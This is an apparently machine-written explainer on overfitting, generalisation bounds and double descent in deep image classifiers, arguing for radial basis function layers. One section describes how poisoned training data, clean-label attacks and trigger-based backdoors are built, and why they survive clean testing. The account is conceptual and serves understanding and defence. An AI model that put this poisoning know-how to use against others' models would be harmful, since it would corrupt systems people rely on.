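# Overfitting, generalisation and feature space in deep networks, and the case for radial basis function layers

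## What do overfitting, generalisation and feature space mean?

In statistics and machine learning, a model overfits when it follows its training examples so closely, including their accidents and errors, that it predicts worse on new ones. Generalisation is success on examples from outside the training set. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable weights, often fit every training example and still predict well, although statisticians long took a perfect fit as a warning of overfitting. Their flexibility also lets them learn wrong labels and examples that an attacker has planted. How a network arranges examples internally may affect both its generalisation and its tendency to learn such bad data. One proposal for exploiting that arrangement is the radial basis function (RBF) layer, which replaces the usual last layer and classifies by distance.

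### Error on training data and on new data

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000 as a test set. A classifier is a function that takes a photograph and returns a class. Its training error is the share of training photographs it gets wrong, and its test error is the share of held-back photographs it gets wrong.

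Test error estimates the true risk, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines as the probability that the classifier errs on a random photograph from the distribution behind the data. Nobody can compute the true risk because that distribution is unknown. The estimate works if training and new photographs come independently from the same distribution. Someone who adds a pattern to photographs at test time breaks that assumption, and the test error then gives no estimate for the altered photographs.

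The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. It can differ widely between models with the same training error and similar numbers of weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network (one whose layers scan the image for local patterns), had about 1.65 million weights. It classified 100% of the training photographs correctly and 86.03% of the test photographs, a gap of about 14 percentage points. A plain network of three fully connected layers, with about 1.74 million weights and the same mild penalty on large weights, also reached 100% in training but only 53.35% on the test set, a gap of almost 47 points.

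Both networks interpolate, meaning that they fit the training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. If 500 training photographs of cats are labelled "dog", an interpolating network returns "dog" for all 500. Some of these fits also count as memorisation, which means fitting a training label that could not have been predicted from the other training data. Interpolation alone does not determine what the network returns for a new photograph of a cat.

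### Capacity and the U-shaped curve

Capacity is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. For problems with two classes, the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but there is no set of four points that they can split in every way, so their VC dimension is three. The number of parameters is a poor substitute for this measure. For example, Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the curves sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

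If, and only if, the capacity of a class of models is finite, a large enough training sample makes the training error of every model in the class a close guide to its true risk, with high probability and whatever the distribution. The larger the capacity, the more data this theorem requires. If a class can fit any labels on a sample of the size in hand, a low training error is uninformative, because it would have appeared whether or not there was a pattern to find. Zhang and colleagues showed that such networks can be trained to fit even random labels, which largely rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small part of the class and so keeps the effective capacity low.

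This theory, and long practice with small models, led people to expect that a model rich enough to fit noise will predict badly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote a standard textbook's statement that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". The theorem itself is weaker, because it only removes the guarantee for high-capacity classes, and a particular one may still do well on a particular kind of data.

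As a model's capacity increases, its test error is expected to follow a U-shaped curve. Training error falls until it reaches zero. Test error falls with it at first, reaches its minimum at what Belkin and colleagues call the "sweet spot", and then rises while training error keeps falling. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with very low capacity might use only the average colour of a photograph. It could tell many ships from many deer but not cats from dogs, so it would do badly on both training and test photographs, which is called underfitting. A classifier with more capacity can learn to recognise ears and muzzles. With more capacity still, it can learn the particular carpet under one mislabelled cat, which lowers its training error but doesn't help it classify other cats.

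Statisticians describe the two arms of the U as bias and variance. Bias is error from a model class too rigid to express the true pattern, and variance is error from sensitivity to the particular training sample. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) quotes an influential 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows how overfitting happens with a simple curve-fitting problem. It fits a sum of polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth S-shaped function and varies the number of terms. With few terms, the sum cannot bend enough to follow the function. As the number of terms approaches the number of samples, the curve has to pass through every noisy point, which distorts it. When the two numbers are equal, training error vanishes and test error peaks. Adding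 still more terms brings test error down again, which the classical picture leaves out.

### Features, clusters and the last layer

A deep classifier has two parts, a feature extractor h and a head g. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, write its output for an image x as g(h(x)). The feature extractor consists of all layers up to the last hidden layer, and turns the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector z = h(x). The head is the final layer, which turns the feature vector into class scores. In the handwritten-digit classifier of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, h returns 512 numbers and g turns these into ten outputs, one for each digit.

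The usual head is linear. Each class k has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k, and its score is

s_k = w_k · z + b_k.

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability. For an example with label y, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, which is near zero when the network gives the label a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the weights of the head and the extractor together, in small steps that reduce the average loss.

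Feature space is the space in which the vectors z lie. Suppose it had only two dimensions, so that each photograph was a dot on a sheet of paper, and there were only three classes. After training, the cats might cluster around the point (4, 1), the dogs around (4, −1) and the trucks around (−4, 0). Distance would then reflect how similar the classes are, with the cat and dog centres 2 units apart and the cat and truck centres about 8. Let the weight vectors be (0.5, 1) for cats, (0.5, −1) for dogs and (−0.5, 0) for trucks, with no offsets. A photograph at the centre of the cat cluster gets scores of 3, 1 and −2, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006.

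With the label "cat", this photograph has a loss of 0.13. If it is wrongly labelled "truck", the loss is 5.13, nearly forty times as much, so a single wrong label can affect the weights more than many correct ones. A linear head assigns each class a region with straight sides and no dents. If correctly classified cats surround the photograph's dot, no choice of weights can assign that dot to "truck" and keep the rest as "cat". To fit the wrong label, the extractor has to move the dot out of the cluster. With 512 dimensions instead of two, examples seldom surround one another in this way, so the head can more often fit a wrong label by itself.

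A linear head also does not measure how far a point lies from the training examples. A feature vector at (40, 10) is about 37 units from the nearest cluster centre, further than any cat, dog or truck in the sketch. Yet its scores are 30, 10 and −20, so the head returns "cat" with near certainty. An RBF layer would score the same point by its distance from each class's stored point.

### Kinds of bad training data

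Training labels can be wrong by accident, and in the simplest model of this label noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues produced such noise on CIFAR-10 by replacing each label, with probability p, with a class picked uniformly at random. One pick in ten returns the true class, so p = 0.2 makes about 18% of the labels wrong. Real annotators make more mistakes on some photographs than on others. For example, they are more likely to label a cat as a "dog" when the photograph is blurred. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, treats this case as Massart noise, in which the error rate depends on the example but stays below one half.

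Diochnos distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples can be corrupted, from poisoning, where an attacker with a budget of changes picks them. The harm also depends on what can be changed in each example. With two classes and random label flips, learning remains possible in principle at any noise rate below one half. But if an adversary can replace both the image and the label in a random fraction of the examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε for every distribution once that fraction reaches ε/(1+ε), or about 4.8% for a target error of 5%. In the proof, the adversary makes the one informative image appear equally often with each label, so the data fit two rival rules equally well. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary photographs are less vulnerable, but it shows why robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

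In the simplest poisoning attack, the attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training set, such as pictures of cats labelled "truck". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by their aim. An availability attack degrades the model on all inputs. Label flipping can do this, though the attacker may need to mislabel a large share of the training set, and the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack changes the predictions for a few chosen inputs and leaves the others unchanged.

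Correctly labelled poison, which the security literature calls "clean-label", suits an attacker who can supply examples but can't control their labels. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus tools then label it. With photographs, the attacker can alter a picture of a dog so slightly that everyone still labels it "dog", while its feature vector moves close to that of one particular cat. Training on the altered picture then tends to make the network classify that cat as a dog. Checking labels can't expose the altered picture because its label is correct, so *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends that defences look for anomalies in the features or in the course of training.

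A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present, such as a small black square in the corner of the photograph. An attacker can create one with poisoned training data, whether mislabelled or correctly labelled. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, points out that tampering with the training code or the finished weights can also create one.

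The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines it more precisely as the probability that the model assigns the target class to a triggered image from another class. Without this restriction, a real truck classified as "truck" would count as a success whenever "truck" was the target. Even with it, the rate for a model with no backdoor can be above zero. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), models trained on clean labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks as deer. A 6% success rate would therefore be suspicious for trucks but not for dogs.

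### Why a clean test cannot rule out a backdoor

We can add a third dimension to the sketch of cats, dogs and trucks, where ordinary photographs have the value 0 and photographs with a black square in the corner have the value 1. If training gives the truck class a weight of 10 in this dimension, a cat photograph with the square scores 3 for "cat" and 8 for "truck", and the network returns "truck" with a probability of about 0.99. For ordinary photographs the weight is multiplied by 0, so their scores and the test error stay exactly the same.

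Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a general version of this in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They considered linear classifiers on data that occupy only some of the available dimensions, with a trigger that points in an unused direction. A learner that minimises training error will, with high probability, learn the backdoor and still achieve low error on clean data, which Manoj and Blum describe as learning two classifiers in one. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs grows with the capacity of the model class but not with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of a very large training set can be tiny.

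Gu and colleagues had already produced the effect in practice. They added a trigger of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of handwritten digits, a corner that is always dark in the originals, and relabelled each triggered digit as the next one up. The average error on clean digits was 0.50% for a normally trained network and 0.48% for the backdoored one. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered digits. In a street-sign detector with a similar backdoor, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, much like the third dimension of the sketch.

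In CIFAR-10 experiments by Truong and colleagues, a network called NasNet had the same accuracy on clean images whether it had overfitted badly to its few poisoned training points or hardly at all. The researchers replaced a tenth of the images in one class, about 1% of the training set, with images from other classes that carried a trigger, and repeated this with each class as the target. With a black square as the trigger, clean accuracy was 93% and the attack success rate was 74%. With a half-transparent pattern built from directions in which the photographs barely vary, clean accuracy was again 93%, but the attack succeeded only 6% of the time.

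## What did networks trained on random labels show?

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training photographs with random ones, standard image classifiers still fitted the labels almost perfectly. The usual theoretical guarantees apply only to models that can't fit noise, so they can't explain why these classifiers predict well on ordinary data.

### The experiment

The researchers used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained the small Inception network, with and without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the outputs of each layer), a small version of the older convolutional network AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with one and three hidden layers. Each of these networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, far more than the 50,000 training photographs. On ImageNet they used the full-sized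 Inception V3.

Besides the true labels, they tried five alterations of the data:

- partly corrupted labels, with the replacement probability p at levels from zero to one;
- random labels throughout;
- shuffled pixels, with one fixed rearrangement for all training and test photographs;
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each photograph;
- Gaussian pixels, which are pure noise with the mean and variance of the real photographs.

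They kept the training settings the same and switched off the usual safeguards against overfitting. The CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
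| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for classifying new photographs. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set, where guessing gives 0.1%.

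The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of label corruption, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the corruption probability p approached one. They evidently learned the pattern that remained in the correct labels while also fitting the wrong ones. Inception also fitted images with altered pixels, and it began to fit random and Gaussian pixels sooner than random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give each its own label. They reported training curves but no test accuracies for the altered pixels.

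They also proved that such fits don't require an enormous network. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for n distinct examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects each example onto a line and gives each hidden unit a threshold between two neighbouring examples. The lowest example on the line then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be found one at a time. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels as in the experiment, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them, which the experiment showed.

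### Switching the safeguards on and off

A regulariser is any device that discourages overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which on CIFAR-10 meant training on random crops of each photograph. Test accuracies on CIFAR-10 with true labels, again in per cent, changed little:

| Network | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither |
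|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

The safeguards add at most about 5 points in any row, whereas moving from the three-layer fully connected network to Inception adds 33. They mattered more on ImageNet. Inception V3 had a test accuracy of 77.84% (training accuracy 92.18%) with augmentation, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Test accuracy was 72.95% with augmentation alone (training 92.33%), 67.18% with weight decay alone (training 90.60%) and 59.80% with none of them (training 99.53%).

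Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Without it, a network still reached 59.80% accuracy among 1,000 classes, which supports "not necessary", although the loss of 18 points is substantial. Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of random ImageNet labels even with dropout and weight decay on, which supports "not sufficient". The one exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay on. A regulariser can therefore prevent a network from fitting noise, but the ones tested usually didn't.

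### Why bounds based on capacity become vacuous

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on 50,000 independent photographs. Its observed error is an average of 50,000 independent outcomes, so it will be close to the true risk. The true risk exceeds the observed error by more than 0.55 percentage points in at most 5% of such samples.

Training breaks this argument because it selects a classifier for its low error on those very photographs. Among a million useless classifiers, some will look better than they are by luck. Uniform convergence deals with this by covering every classifier in the class at once. The probability that at least one of them looks much too good is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. For a class H of finite size |H|, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain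 Generalization*, give the resulting bound, which holds for every classifier h in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here R is the true risk, R̂ the training error and n the number of examples. For a million classifiers, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.013, or 1.3 points. At 32 bits each, the 1,649,402 weights of the small Inception network allow 2 to the power of 52,780,864 settings, and the square root is about 19, or 1,900 points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds but rules out no possible error rate.

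Measuring capacity better than by counting settings would not give a useful bound if the bound still depended only on the class of classifiers and the number of examples. On random labels, the small Inception network had a generalisation gap of 90 points, so a valid bound for the classifiers that training can reach must be at least 90 points. Because the bound ignores the labels, it is the same for the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. With ten classes, a guarantee of at most 90% error is no better than guessing.

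Zhang and colleagues make the point with Rademacher complexity, which measures directly how well a class can fit random labels. For classifiers with outputs of +1 or −1, it is

E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ],

where each σ_i is a fair coin flip between +1 and −1. If some classifier matches every sequence of flips, every term in the sum is 1 and so is the average, which is the largest possible value. They raise the same objection to uniform stability, a measure of how much a trained model can change when one training example changes, because it too ignores how the labels relate to the images.

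### The noise floor

Noisy labels limit these bounds in a way that more data cannot cure. Suppose that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q = 0.1 of new examples because their labels are unpredictable. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider an interpolating classifier ĥ, whose training error is zero:

R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) = R(ĥ) − 0 ≥ q = 0.1.

The gap between training and test error is at least 10 points, whether there are 50,000 training examples or 50 billion, so no valid bound on it can be lower. For a class of fixed, finite capacity, the uniform convergence bound shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. It therefore can't apply to a method that keeps fitting noisy data exactly.

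Sterkenburg and colleagues call any bound for such a method vacuous. That seems too strong, because a bound of 12 points would still be informative in this example. A network with a gap of 10 points can still predict well. It could fit 5,000 wrong labels among 50,000 and return the true class for every new photograph. Its error would then be 10% on test labels with the same noise, which is the lowest achievable, and zero on correct labels.

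These results do not contradict the classical theorem, which gives no guarantee that high-capacity classes will generalise but does not imply that they will fail to. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the actual data or on the particular solution that training finds.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's case against uniform convergence

Many theorists responded by applying uniform convergence to a smaller class of networks, usually those whose weights stay small or close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test error fell with the number of training examples m roughly as m^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and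 raised the bounds by about 60%. They trained these networks on one example at a time, and the bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case where even a smaller class of functions can't make the method work. In their simplest example, a linear classifier separates two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has a few informative coordinates and a very large number that contain only noise. After one training step, the informative part of the weights adds 4 to the score for the correct class. The noisy part is the sum of every training example's noise multiplied by its label.

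On a training example, this noisy part adds about 32, because the example's own noise is one of the terms in the sum. On a new example, the noise matches nothing in the weights and adds almost nothing, so the score stays near 4 and the classifier is right. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the labels, changes each example's score to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every one wrong.

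The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. Uniform convergence compares every classifier with every dataset in one collection of typical samples. The theorist may exclude a small share of samples as untypical, but must exclude the same ones for all classifiers, so some classifier's reversed dataset always remains. If that classifier has an error of 1% on test data and 100% on its reversed dataset, the bound must be at least 99 percentage points. This holds even for a class that contains only classifiers that training produces, all with a test error of 1% or less.

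They found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, so its boundary was wrong right next to the training data even though it was accurate almost everywhere else.

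*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that this result is compatible with the classical theorem, because uniform convergence may be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that uniform convergence could explain generalisation in networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and they only conjecture that ordinary deep networks resemble their examples.

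Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that one can apply the method to a stand-in for the trained classifier. They split the expected gap into three parts: the difference in true risk between the classifier and the stand-in, the stand-in's gap, and the difference in training error between the two. In linear regression, for example, the stand-in is the model that the same procedure would have produced from noise-free labels. Uniform convergence bounds only the stand-in's gap, so it doesn't explain the original classifier's gap by itself, and other arguments have to bound the two differences.

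### The reply from compression

Another reply is to keep the large class but weight its classifiers unequally. Before seeing the data, one gives each classifier h a weight P(h), called its prior, with the weights summing to at most one. The term ln |H| in the bound then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a classifier with a large prior gets a tight bound however many others the class contains. If the prior favours short computer files, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a network that compresses to C bits. With 50,000 examples, the bound on test error is about 24 percentage points above the training error for a network of one kilobyte, and about 75 points above it for one of ten kilobytes.

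PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a probability distribution Q over networks. They bound the average error of networks drawn from Q, and the bound increases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q departs from the prior P. If many nearby settings of the weights predict equally well, Q can be broad and the divergence small.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for networks of practical size, though its bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%. Lotfi and colleagues compressed their networks much further. They trained each network only along a limited number of random directions in the space of its weights, rounded the resulting numbers to a few levels and gave common levels shorter codes. Their bounds on test error were 11.6% for MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet. Networks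 trained on shuffled labels or pixels were harder to compress and had worse bounds, so this measure distinguishes learning from fitting noise. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the method to language models, where the compressed file only needs to describe the change in weights since the initial training.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses such bounds to argue that understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalisation, "and it never did". Wilson argues that a model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalise if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with its low-order terms but can also fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes,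 which predict from the similarity between examples, also reproduce the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. They fit every label, and their accuracy on new photographs declines gradually as the corruption increases.

These examples make a good case that the phenomenon is not peculiar to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a similarity-based method, applied to the outputs of random image filters, could fit the CIFAR-10 training data exactly and have 17% test error. The bounds are weaker evidence. To show how tight they can be, Wilson cites a 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10, which Lotfi and colleagues obtained by learning the prior from part of the training data. They also showed that testing this prior network on the remaining training data gives a comparable bound. The 16.6% therefore mostly reflects a test on held-out examples, and Lotfi and colleagues consider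 bounds with a prior fixed in advance, such as the 58.2%, more informative about why networks generalise.

Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their constructed examples. They suggest that compression succeeds elsewhere by removing the noisy part of the solution. If so, the bound applies only to the compressed network and doesn't explain the original network's generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only if networks that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the data and part of a wider dispute over simplicity.

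### The tightest current bounds

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the error of an ordinary network without compressing it. In *Bound to Disagree*, they train a second network that is easier to analyse, bound its error, and add a bound on how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled photographs. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with a CIFAR-10 test error of 5.8%, this gave a bound of 17.4%. A bound based on the size of the weights was about 4 × 10²¹% for the same network. The 17.4% bound again relies on held-out data, because the second network trains on a random subset of the labelled examples and is tested on the rest. When they used compression to analyse the second network, the bound was 35.1%.

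Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtained an error bound of 12.4% for the deeper ResNet-50, which had a test error of 4.3%, and 13.0% for ResNet-18, which had a test error of 4.7%. They split the training set into five parts and trained five more networks, each with a different part left out. They then classified each photograph in the left-out part by a vote among its nearest neighbours in that network's feature space. The bound is the sum of how often the vote was wrong, how often it differed from the network's own prediction, and how often that network disagreed with the one trained on the full set, plus allowances for sampling error. For ResNet-50, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%.

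With features from DINOv2, a large network already trained on other images, the bound for CIFAR-10 fell to 1.4%. This bound applies to the nearest-neighbour vote on those features, so the disagreement terms are zero.

An ordinary test set still gives a better guarantee. ResNet-50 misclassified 4.3% of 10,000 test photographs, so the formula for a single fixed classifier puts its true error rate at no more than about 5.5%, with 95% confidence.

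## When is fitting every training point harmless, harmful or useful?

Two networks can fit the same wrong labels perfectly and still differ widely in test error. How much a wrong label harms predictions depends on how far its influence spreads beyond its own example, which varies with network size, training length and data dimension. If an unusual label is correct, the same influence can improve predictions for similar examples.

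### Double descent over model size

In double descent, test error peaks and then falls again as the model grows. Belkin and colleagues named the pattern, which Lavie and colleagues showed in curve fitting. The peak lies at the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size at which training error reaches zero. Wilson traces the pattern to work by Opper about three decades before it was named.

Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with a weighted sum of random waves, equivalent to a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. With 10,000 waves, the model fitted the digits exactly but could not classify new ones. With more waves, test error fell below the minimum reached with fewer than 10,000, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many. A network with one trained hidden layer gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits. Its threshold for fitting every digit was 40,000 weights,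 or about 50 hidden units, which is one weight for each of the ten outputs on each digit.

At the threshold, roughly one setting of the weights fits the data, noise included. A larger model has many settings that fit, and common training methods tend to find one with small weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a curve through ten points. With 40 random features, the norm of the coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares), scaled for the number of features, was about 695. With 4,000, it was about 159, and the curve was smoother.

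Linear regression shows how high the peak can be. Suppose the labels are a linear function of p features plus noise of variance σ², and the features are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Below the threshold, least squares has one solution. Above it, many solutions fit all n training points exactly, and we take the one with the smallest norm. On average, the noise then adds this much to the squared test error:

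σ² p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and σ² n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1.

With n = 1,000 training points, fitting the noise adds about σ² to the expected test error for 500 features. This rises to 110σ² for 990 features and 111σ² for 1,010, then falls to σ² for 2,000 and 0.11σ² for 10,000. But with 10,000 equally strong features, the smallest-norm solution leaves 90% of the signal's variance unexplained. The second descent therefore helps only if the signal lies in directions that the solution favours.

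Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same curve in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied the width of ResNet-18 and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Test error peaked at about the width where the network could just fit the training set. More label noise, more training data and data augmentation each moved the peak towards larger networks. Without added label noise, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but test error for ResNets still peaked on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

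To unify these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. They conjecture that greater complexity reduces test error except in a critical region, where this number is close to n, the number of training examples. More data can then increase test error by bringing a model into the critical region. Some of their translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. The conjecture is hard to test precisely because they have no principled cut-off for "roughly zero" and can't predict the width of the critical region.

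### Double descent during training

Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a single large network can pass through the critical region as it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The test error of large networks fell, rose near the point of perfect fit and then fell again. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In networks too small to fit the data, test error fell throughout training.

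In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) tracked separately how networks fitted correctly and wrongly labelled examples. They gave about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs a wrong label and trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers. For the first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network fitted only the correct labels. Between 100 and 7,000 epochs it also fitted the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. After that the test loss fell, although the network still fitted the wrong labels. The smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well, but their test loss stagnated or rose instead of falling again.

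In the two larger networks, the average features of correctly and wrongly labelled photographs of the same class moved apart in the later layers. Kubo and colleagues suggest that one part of the network comes to represent the general pattern while the rest fits the noise. The five-layer network had a similar separation but no second descent, so separation alone can't explain the second descent. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise also removed the double descent during training.

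Practitioners seldom see either form of double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect is not expected under common practices such as early stopping, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision networks improve with size. The second descent also doesn't show how much of the harm from wrong labels remains once a network is large.

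### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their expected test error as the number of training examples grows without limit. R* is the lowest error any predictor can achieve, given the noise in the labels.

| Regime | Regression, squared error | Classification, K equally common classes |
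|---|---|---|
| Benign | approaches R* | approaches R* |
| Tempered | approaches a finite value above R* | approaches a value between R* and 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit | approaches 1 − 1/K, the error of guessing |

One-nearest-neighbour prediction is a simple tempered method. It gives each new input the label of the closest training example, and it fits every training label because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. Suppose there are two well-separated classes, cats and trucks, and a random fraction q of the training labels is flipped. With enough data, the nearest neighbour of a new cat is almost always another cat, whose label is wrong with probability q. A fraction of about q of the test predictions therefore differs from the clean labels, however large the training set.

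With q = 0.1, the error on clean test labels is 10%. If the test labels contain the same noise, a prediction counts as wrong when either the training label or the test label is flipped, but not both. The error is then 2q(1 − q), or 18%, compared with 10% for a perfect classifier. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describe the general result as roughly twice the lowest possible error. A majority vote among 15 neighbours would be wrong on only about 0.003% of clean test labels, but it would no longer fit every training label.

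Some methods fit every label and are still benign. One predicts a weighted average of the training labels, where each label's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches its training point. The resulting function has a narrow spike at each noisy point and is close to the truth elsewhere. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the difference between benign and tempered methods in terms of information. Any method that fits every label exactly has to store all of the label noise, which is about 23,500 bits for 50,000 two-class labels with q = 0.1. A benign method expresses none of this noise in its predictions for new inputs, and a tempered method expresses a fixed fraction of it.

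Mallinar and colleagues derived all three regimes for kernel regression, which makes predictions using a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The kernel's eigenvalues measure how heavily it weights each of a series of patterns. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i to the power −α, with α above 1, the test error of an exact fit approaches ασ², where σ² is the noise variance. For the Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with distance, α is 1 + 1/d in d dimensions. The test error then exceeds its minimum by σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions.

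The Gaussian kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with squared distance, has eigenvalues that shrink much faster, and an exact fit is catastrophic. Adding a fixed penalty on large coefficients makes the fit benign. The Gaussian kernel is a radial basis function, so classifying by distance does not by itself protect a model from wrong labels. However, the kernel method has an adjustable weight for every training example, while an RBF layer with one prototype per class has far less freedom. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not rigorous, but experiments on artificial data matched its results.

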